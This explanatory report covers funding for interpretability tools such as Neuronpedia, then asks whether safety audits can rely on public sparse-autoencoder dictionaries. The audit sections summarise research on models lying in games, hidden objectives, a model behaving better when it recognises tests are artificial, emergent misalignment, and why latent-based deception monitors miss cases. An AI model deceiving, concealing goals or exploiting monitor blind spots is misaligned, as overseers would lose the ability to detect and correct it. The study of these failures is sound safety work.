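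### A publicly funded alternative

The main public investment in this kind of infrastructure is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led from Northeastern University. The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant for it in 2024. NDIF runs large open models on shared hardware, and researchers send it experiments that read or change the models' activations. This lets research groups study models that are too large for their own computers.

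NDIF also makes nnsight, an open-source library for writing these experiments. In January 2026 Neuronpedia was using nnsight for several models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, so public money was indirectly supporting a website that also had private funders. By the end of August, Neuronpedia had moved its production work to its own software, interp-engine.

NDIF's grant is 300 times the full amount Meyer requested, but the two aren't directly comparable. NDIF's grant covers several years, and NDIF has to provide computing for very large models as well as software. NDIF also doesn't maintain a public database of labels, so its grant doesn't solve the problem of Neuronpedia's short grants. The NSF's grant to NDIF does show that a public funder is willing to treat access to model internals as research infrastructure.

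### How biology has paid for its databases

Biologists have tried most of these arrangements for longer. The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR), which collects genetic information on a small plant that many laboratories study, opened in 1999 with money from the NSF. The NSF was paying about $1.6 million a year when it decided in 2009 to phase out its support, and the funding ended in 2013.

TAIR's staff set up a non-profit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began charging for access. Companies paid first, followed by universities and individual researchers. Leonore Reiser and colleagues (2016) report in *Sustainable Funding for Biocuration* that TAIR was supporting itself a year after the change. It has run on subscriptions since.

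Subscriptions made TAIR less open. People without one can view only a limited number of pages, and TAIR releases newly curated data to everyone after a year. That is a reasonable compromise for plant genes, but a year's delay would do more harm to feature labels because new models appear so quickly.

Databases for other laboratory organisms remained on public grants, but in 2016 the US National Human Genome Research Institute, which paid for several of them, planned to combine them and cut the funding for each by 30%. Thousands of scientists signed a letter of protest. That year, six of the databases and the Gene Ontology formed the Alliance of Genome Resources to share software and present their data in the same way.

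FlyBase, the database for fruit flies, lost funding more suddenly. In May 2025 the US government cancelled many research grants at Harvard, including one that gave FlyBase about $2 million a year. *The Transmitter*, a neuroscience news site, reported in August that Harvard was laying off all eight people on its FlyBase team. The database also had teams at other universities, and it asked its users for donations. In September a federal judge ruled that the government had cancelled Harvard's grants unlawfully. Even when such a ruling restores a grant, experienced curators may already have taken other jobs.

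The government was in a dispute with the university that held FlyBase's grant. Nobody had decided that the database was bad or that biologists no longer needed it. Public funding had supported it for about three decades, far longer than any interpretability tool has existed, but routing so much of that money through one university left the database vulnerable.

Most biological databases don't last nearly that long. In *Longevity of Biological Databases* (2015), Teresa Attwood and colleagues looked up 326 databases from a 1997 catalogue. After 18 years, about 62% had disappeared, 14% were still online but no longer updated, and 23% were active. If the active databases had declined at a steady rate, the yearly survival rate $s$ would satisfy

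$$s^{18} = 0.23, \qquad s \approx 0.92$$

About 8% of the databases would have closed each year, and half within nine years. Some of these closures were probably harmless, because a better database had absorbed the data or the project had ended. The study counted databases rather than users, so it can't show how much research the closures disrupted.

Research funders set up the Global Biodata Coalition in 2020 to coordinate their support for life science databases. It named 37 Global Core Biodata Resources in 2022 and expanded the list to 52 in 2023. Listed resources must be open, widely used and important to the life sciences as a whole. The designation doesn't come with money, but a database's managers can cite it when they ask their own funders for support. The list also makes it easier to see how many essential databases depend on the same few agencies.

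Chiara Gabella and colleagues (2017) compared twelve ways of paying for UniProt in *Funding Knowledgebases*. They found that most would conflict with open or fair access, and that some couldn't cover the full cost. They recommended that funding agencies set aside a fixed percentage of their research grants for core databases, and estimated that less than 1% of the world's spending on life science grants would be enough. Several of them worked for an institute that helps run UniProt, so they had an interest in the answer. But their proposal does address the main weakness of project grants, which is that databases have to present maintenance as new research every few years.

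### Which model suits interpretability?

The main funding models have different weaknesses.

| Funding model | Example | Continuity | Openness | Independence from model developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project grants | TransformerLens in 2025 | Months to a year | Full | Depends on the funder |
| General philanthropic support | The LTFF's year of funding for Neuronpedia | Lasts while the funder does | Full | Usually good, but donors may have made their money in AI |
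| Laboratory sponsorship | Gemma Scope 2 | Large releases with no promise of another | Open weights, with design choices made inside the company | Low |
| Subscriptions | TAIR since 2013 | Good while enough users pay | Limited for new data | Good if no single customer dominates |
| Public core funding | FlyBase until 2025 | Often decades, but politically exposed | Full | High |

Independence is a bigger concern here than for most biological databases because the companies that make the models also pay for many of the tools used to examine them. Seven of the nine featured releases on Neuronpedia's 2026 home page came from Anthropic, researchers in its fellowship programme, or Google DeepMind. Google made 18 of the 40 models listed. Anthropic is the only model developer among the named supporters. It doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, so Neuronpedia couldn't host dictionaries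 for them without the company's help.

This closeness has practical benefits because Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ many of the people who develop the methods. In August 2025 both companies worked with Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research to publish a survey of circuit tracing, along with open-source transcoders (Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). A database would have much less to offer if its maintainers refused to work with companies.

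There is no evidence that a sponsor has asked Neuronpedia to hide or change a result. But maintainers who depend on a company's goodwill may hold back information before anyone at the company has expressed a view. When Decode Research applied for the grant to label Gemma Scope, Chen found the application short on detail. Lin said some details had been left out in case Google DeepMind didn't want them revealed. Lin then realised that the project was already public and added them, so nothing important was lost.

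Philanthropy only partly solves the funding problem. EA Funds reports that other funders are looking for ways to spend billions of dollars from AI company employees. These donors may be quite willing to fund work that embarrasses their employers, but many will own shares in those companies. Maintainers who want their database to be clearly independent should therefore publish how much it receives from each source.

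Subscriptions would be hard to introduce. TAIR could charge because thousands of plant scientists needed its curated data and many of their libraries already paid for journals. Neuronpedia released its data under an open licence, so other people could legally host a free copy. Interpretability resources also have fewer university users, so AI companies might become the largest subscribers, which would bring back the problem of independence. Charging for heavy computing, such as large numbers of steering requests, would be more practical and would keep the labels free.

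Public core funding has the best record on openness and independence, and NDIF is a precedent for it. The FlyBase case suggests seeking grants from more than one country and having more than one institution hold them. But public agencies are slow, and a grant application written for Gemma 2 could easily be out of date by the time the money arrived.

Private funders could adopt Gabella's idea sooner. The LTFF's managers are sending part of their remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. If four rounds a year were that large, setting aside 1% of the total would provide $600,000 to $1 million a year. That would cover Lin's 2024 budget of $250,000 and two developers at OpenRefine's rate. The fund could also require grantees to spend part of the money on correcting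 records, since none of the grants described here was specifically for that.

### Letting tools die

Not every tool deserves permanent support. When Neuronpedia relaunched in 2024, Lin and Bloom expected to abandon some of what they built. A visualisation made to test one hypothesis, for example, becomes less useful once researchers have settled the question. They wrote in the announcement that the site would be doing well if it could "continuously make itself obsolete". They also planned for the possibility that SAEs would disappoint, and hoped the site would help people find out quickly.

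AI agents strengthen the case for no longer maintaining some software. Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that an interpretability tool often costs "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt" to build. Neuronpedia wrote interp-engine from scratch with AI assistance, and Larson is developing a system in which Claude drafts the code that connects TransformerLens to a new kind of model. Paying a person for years to maintain a library may be a poor use of money if an agent can rebuild it in a day.

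Code that agents can write quickly still needs checking. Neuronpedia could test interp-engine against rival engines only because other people had maintained them. The comparisons also exposed errors in some of those rivals, which Lin's team helped to fix. If every group used an engine newly written by its own agent, each engine might contain different mistakes, and there would be no established version to compare them with. Lin and colleagues also point out that these quickly built tools are hard to find and poorly organised, so in April they launched a public directory of them, which someone now has to maintain.

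An agent also can't recreate a lost dictionary or its labels, because retraining and relabelling would produce different ones. Papers that cite particular latents or labels need the original files, even if nobody uses them for new work.

Researchers may also return to older methods. In November 2026 Neuronpedia returned to neurons and published data on 8.6 million of them in nine models, with 1.3 million community explanations (Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*). If everyone had deleted their neuron data when SAEs became popular, researchers would have had little to compare new explanations against.

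Stewards who close a service can avoid most of this loss by keeping the files. At a typical cloud price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing five terabytes costs roughly $100 a month, not counting downloads. In 2024, when the site covered only one small model, Lin budgeted 30 to 50 times as much for servers and databases. A frozen copy wouldn't let visitors steer a model or test a latent on new text, but it would preserve the evidence behind published claims. A university library or public data archive could hold the copy, so its survival wouldn't depend on the organisation that ran the website.

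## Can safety audits rely on public dictionaries and labels?

A safety audit checks whether a model might cause harm. Auditors can test its behaviour, but a model that conceals something may behave well during the tests, so some auditors also want to look inside it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

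Auditors could use a public dictionary to look for unexpected behaviour, to test for a named property such as deception, or to monitor a model while people use it. The same fault in a dictionary affects each use differently.

| Use | Missing latent | Wrong label | Version mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unexpected behaviour | The behaviour stays hidden and nobody notices | A false lead, which follow-up tests expose, or a relevant latent that the auditor skips without noticing | Irrelevant latents appear, which a check of the reconstruction error may expose |
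| Testing for a named property | The test finds nothing, which looks like a pass | The auditor tests a different property and notices only by trying known examples | The latent is too active or too quiet, which known examples may expose |
| Continuous monitoring | The alarm never sounds | Reviewers notice false alarms but not missed cases | The alarm rate changes after an update, which people notice if they track it |

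Auditors are much more likely to notice a latent that activates when it shouldn't than one that fails to activate when it should, because only the first error comes with activating text they can read. This is a serious problem for audits, whose most important conclusion is often that a model does not do something.

Monitoring also needs a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it flags 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

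### Detecting a known property

An auditor who knows what to look for can collect examples and train a linear probe instead of using a dictionary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations on the last token. For the dictionary approach, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They also applied five ordinary methods, including a linear probe, to the raw activations.

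They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random example with the property than to a random example without it. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. To make the comparison realistic, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on a validation set and uses it on new data. This practitioner chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, but having that option slightly lowered the average result. SAEs also failed to help when there were few examples, when one class was rare or when some training labels were wrong, which were the conditions where the team had expected them to be most useful.

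Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers on one dataset, using latents from every token in the text. When Kantamneni's team did the same on 60 datasets, the SAE classifier beat a baseline that used only the last token 19.6% of the time. When the baseline could use every token too, the SAE classifier won only 8.7% of the time, so much of its apparent advantage had come from the weak baseline.

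Some latents failed in ways that an auditor could easily miss. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French. It did not activate at all on the French phrase. Another latent distinguished Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for Italy would not have found it.

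In a test more relevant to safety, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained detectors to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They then tried the detectors on datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) that were not used in training. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters without following it.

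A linear probe had an AUC of more than 0.999 on these new prompts. The best single latent did clearly worse even on the training data. Classifiers using about 20 latents could fit the training data but did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. The team had expected them to do better than the probe there, because a classifier with only a few meaningful latents should have fewer chances to learn irrelevant patterns.

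Part of the problem was that the original SAEs for the instruction-tuned model were trained on web-style text presented as user prompts, without real conversations. Training them further on conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe. The SAE's reconstruction also lost some information, since a probe trained on it scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations.

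Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the right features or whether harmful intent is not a combination of a few features. Either way, the probe detected harmful intent better than the SAE did, and it took little compute to run. These results, along with similarly disappointing ones from other groups, persuaded the team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The researchers still consider SAEs useful for investigating mysterious failures, and do not think that everyone should stop working on them.

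Newer SAE designs reconstruct better but may not solve the problem, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about Kantamneni's study. The study compared eight designs and found that the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Choosing latents by label, and steering with them

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts in each of four layers of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, so each already had a latent that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept.

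| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The detection results are especially relevant to an auditor who searches Neuronpedia. The latents whose labels matched the concepts had an average AUC of only 0.695. When Wu's team instead used 144 labelled examples to choose the best latent for each concept, the average rose to 0.917. So the dictionaries often contained a much better detector than the latent with the matching label. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so detection was fairly easy in this test, and the same latents might do worse on real conversations.

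The steering score combines how well an answer includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads as fluent English. Choosing latents from examples didn't improve the score. Even difference in means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, steered better than the SAE. Wu and colleagues partly blame the public labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. They also used base-model dictionaries on the instruction-tuned 2B model, which may have put the SAE at a small disadvantage.

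Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied by giving latents new labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for latents active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and a small share in other posts. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents with little direct influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. They also chose a steering strength for each latent.

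On several of the sites, the selected latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in Wu's tests, though prompting still did better. A random sample of 100 latents with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as low as Wu's team had found, so the two results are consistent. Jørgensen and Hansen showed that some latents steer well if people choose and label them carefully, but a typical latent with a public label still steers poorly.

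Topics like baseball may also be easier to steer towards than many of Wu's concepts, and prompting scores rose with the new labels too. But steering is useful in an audit mainly for testing whether a latent does what its label suggests, so the latent doesn't need to control the model better than a prompt does. The new labels passed that test surprisingly often. The selection worked almost as well without the step that measured influence on the output.

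### Labels for deception

Topics are also easier to label than deception, which depends on a model's knowledge and goals. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested deception labels with a game in which players have secret identities. The model had to state its identity, and a truthful answer would probably lose it the game. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

The researchers then looked at latents with automatic labels about deception in public dictionaries for Gemma and Llama models. Most of the Gemma latents they examined did not activate during most of the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, they amplified and suppressed more than 100 latents related to deception, one at a time, and none of this stopped the model from lying. Using the same method to suppress a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

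An auditor who had relied on these labels would have wrongly concluded that the models were honest. But the labels may have accurately described the text that activates the latents. A latent that responds to stories about betrayal could reasonably be labeled "deception and betrayal" and still be inactive when the model itself tells a lie. The model may also treat a false statement in a game as role-play and represent it differently from a lie to a user.

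In a second experiment, the team gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the latents active when it made an illegal trade with those active when it refused. Without using labels, they found patterns that separated the two groups. This suggests that the dictionaries contained relevant information not captured by the deception labels. However, the most distinctive latents had labels such as "Financial trading transactions", so they may have tracked whether the text described a trade rather than whether the model was being dishonest. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary, and some models played the game only twice.

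Linear probes may also be better for detecting deception. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes outperformed SAE probes at this task. A probe still needs reliable examples of deception, which are hard to collect if researchers can't tell when a model is sincere.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most of the negative results concern the wrong task. In detection and steering, researchers start with a concept and need a tool that acts on it. SAEs are more useful when researchers are looking for the concept, such as which properties of a news headline attract readers. A linear probe can't list candidate properties, because someone has to choose what it should detect.

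Their argument also explains why unreliable latents do less harm in discovery than in detection. Suppose a latent suggests that headlines about protests attract more readers. A researcher can mark which headlines mention protests and count the clicks, so the conclusion no longer depends on the latent. If the latent had missed half of the protest headlines, this step would reveal it. In detection, each of those misses would be an error in the final result.

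This deals well with false leads, but it doesn't help when a dangerous behaviour has no latent. Discovery with an SAE can therefore give much better evidence that a model has a problem than that it has none.

The most relevant success for safety is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which compared GPT-4o's latents before and after training on narrow bad advice. The researchers ranked the latents by how much their activation increased on 44 prompts. They then steered with the top 1,000 and selected the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

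One of the ten latents seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. Its activity also distinguished misaligned models from others, and sometimes revealed a problem before the usual test of the models' answers did. The researchers chose which latents to study by their activity and effects and interpreted them afterwards, so a wrong label could not have determined the choice.

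They knew which models were misaligned, though, and could compare them with the original. An auditor with a single model and no known misbehaviour has a much harder task.

SAEs can also expose faults in the data used for an audit. In an early version of Smith's experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a detector could have scored well without detecting harm. The team removed such differences before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an ordinary probe to find similar faults, by looking at the text on which it was most active. SAEs therefore aren't necessary for finding these faults, but public dictionaries make the search convenient.

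### Private dictionaries in laboratories' audits

Laboratories can train dictionaries on models whose weights they don't release. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and they succeeded with tools that included SAEs. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and it failed. Searching the training data by meaning also worked well, so the result is better evidence for giving auditors more access than for using SAEs.

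Anthropic has since used private dictionaries for system cards, the reports that accompany its models. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card (2025), researchers used an SAE to find features that were related to fake or suspicious situations and had become more active during training. When they suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that the model had behaved better partly because it detected that the tests were artificial. For the Claude Opus 4.6 card (2026), researchers also used activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

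Outsiders can read these findings and repeat some of the behavioural tests through the public service, but they can't look for counterexamples to a label, measure how often a latent fails to activate when it should, or train a second dictionary. OpenAI's persona study is easier to check indirectly, because its appendix describes the bad advice and the prompts that produced it. Other researchers can train an open model on similar data and look for a similar latent, but they can't test the one in GPT-4o.

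Anyone can check public dictionaries, but they describe open models, so they can't be used to audit Claude or GPT-4o. Laboratories could make their private dictionaries easier to check by letting outside auditors run their own text through them and by publishing random activating examples alongside the strongest ones. Neither step would require laboratories to release the model's weights.

### Benign variants mistaken for causes of disease

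Clinical genetics shows the risk of using an incomplete reference to make important decisions. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a usually inherited thickening of the heart muscle, affects about one person in 500 and can cause sudden death. If a laboratory finds a variant in a patient that is thought to cause the disease, doctors can test the patient's relatives for it. A mistake about the variant can alarm healthy relatives who carry it and falsely reassure those who don't.

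In *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (2016), Manrai, Funke and colleagues used public data on the protein-coding parts of people's genomes to look for supposedly causal variants that were too common in the general population to be plausible causes. They then searched almost ten years of records from a leading testing laboratory to see whether patients had received reports based on these variants.

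Five of the 94 variants they examined were particularly common. Depending on the variant, between 2.9% and 27.1% of Black Americans carried it, compared with 0.02% to 2.9% of white Americans. Even the lowest figure for Black Americans is hard to reconcile with a disease that affects 0.2% of people. If every case occurred in a carrier, only about 7% of carriers could have the disease:

$$\frac{0.002}{0.029} \approx 0.07$$

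Several patients, all of African or unspecified ancestry, had received reports that wrongly described one of their variants as disease-causing. The laboratory later reclassified all of these variants as benign.

The original studies had included too few healthy Black people in their comparison groups. If 3% of Black Americans and 0.02% of white Americans carried a harmless variant, a comparison group of 100 white people would include no carriers 98% of the time, so finding the variant in a patient would look significant. A group of 100 Black people would include no carriers only about 5% of the time. Simulations by Manrai's team suggested that including even small numbers of Black Americans would probably have prevented the errors.

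Larger reference sets made such errors much easier to find. In *Analysis of Protein-Coding Genetic Variation in 60,706 Humans* (2016), Monkol Lek and colleagues reviewed 192 supposedly disease-causing variants that were suspiciously common in their data. Only nine had enough evidence to support a link with disease. Manrai and colleagues expected more reclassifications as researchers sequenced more populations. Brunt and Northrup (2023), in *Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusiveness in Genetic Analysis*, describe misclassification as a persistent risk. *Geographical and Ethnic Heterogeneity in Genetic Dilated Cardiomyopathies* reports that knowledge of a related heart disease comes mainly from studying people of European ancestry.

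An auditor could make the same mistake by finding a latent that is active when a model lies and checking it against too little honest text. The latent might respond to any game with secret identities, or to any conversation about money. The comparison text should include honest answers in the same settings and in every language the model will be used in. Checking more text can correct a label, but it can't add a latent that the dictionary lacks.

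### What to check before relying on a latent

An auditor might want to use, for example, latent 15809 in Gemma-3-27B-IT, which is labeled "deception, lying, dishonesty". It was active on roughly 165,000 of the tokens behind its dashboard, but the dashboard shows only a tiny fraction of these, so an auditor should read a random sample from the whole range of activation. They should also record how often the latent is active on three separate groups of text: known lies, honest answers to similar questions, and text about lying, such as a crime story. The third group is needed because the label alone doesn't show whether the latent responds to lies or to the subject of lying.

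A second dictionary can show whether the latent depends on one training run. The latent is in layer 34, which isn't among the four layers for which Google provides extra seeds, but Google released other transcoders for that layer with different widths and L0 values. The auditor should look for latents that respond to the same examples, since similar directions alone can be misleading. In a public GPT-2 dictionary, Bal found that a few latents were the closest match by direction for dozens of unrelated concepts. If nothing similar appears in the second dictionary, the first latent may still be a useful detector, but the auditor has more reason to test it on new data.

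Next, the auditor should suppress and amplify the latent in situations where the model could lie, and compare the results with equally strong changes to unrelated latents. Without that comparison, a drop in lying might only mean that the intervention made the model less coherent. If suppressing the latent has no effect, the latent may still be useful for detecting lies, because a model can represent something without using it in the answer. But the auditor shouldn't describe it as a cause of the lying.

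Finally, the auditor should train a linear probe on the same examples and test both detectors on a separate set. If the probe does clearly better, as it did for harmful intent, it is the better choice for monitoring, though the latent might still help explain what the probe responds to. The auditor should look closely at cases where the probe is active and the latent is not, because they may reveal a feature that the SAE has absorbed or missed. The auditor should also retest both detectors whenever the developer updates the model.

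These checks also help the auditor judge how far to trust a negative result. If a detector catches all $n$ known lies in a test, it could still miss up to about $3/n$ of similar lies, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 10% with 30 known lies and 1% with 300. It applies only to lies like the ones in the test, so the detector could miss a much larger share if a model lies in a new way.
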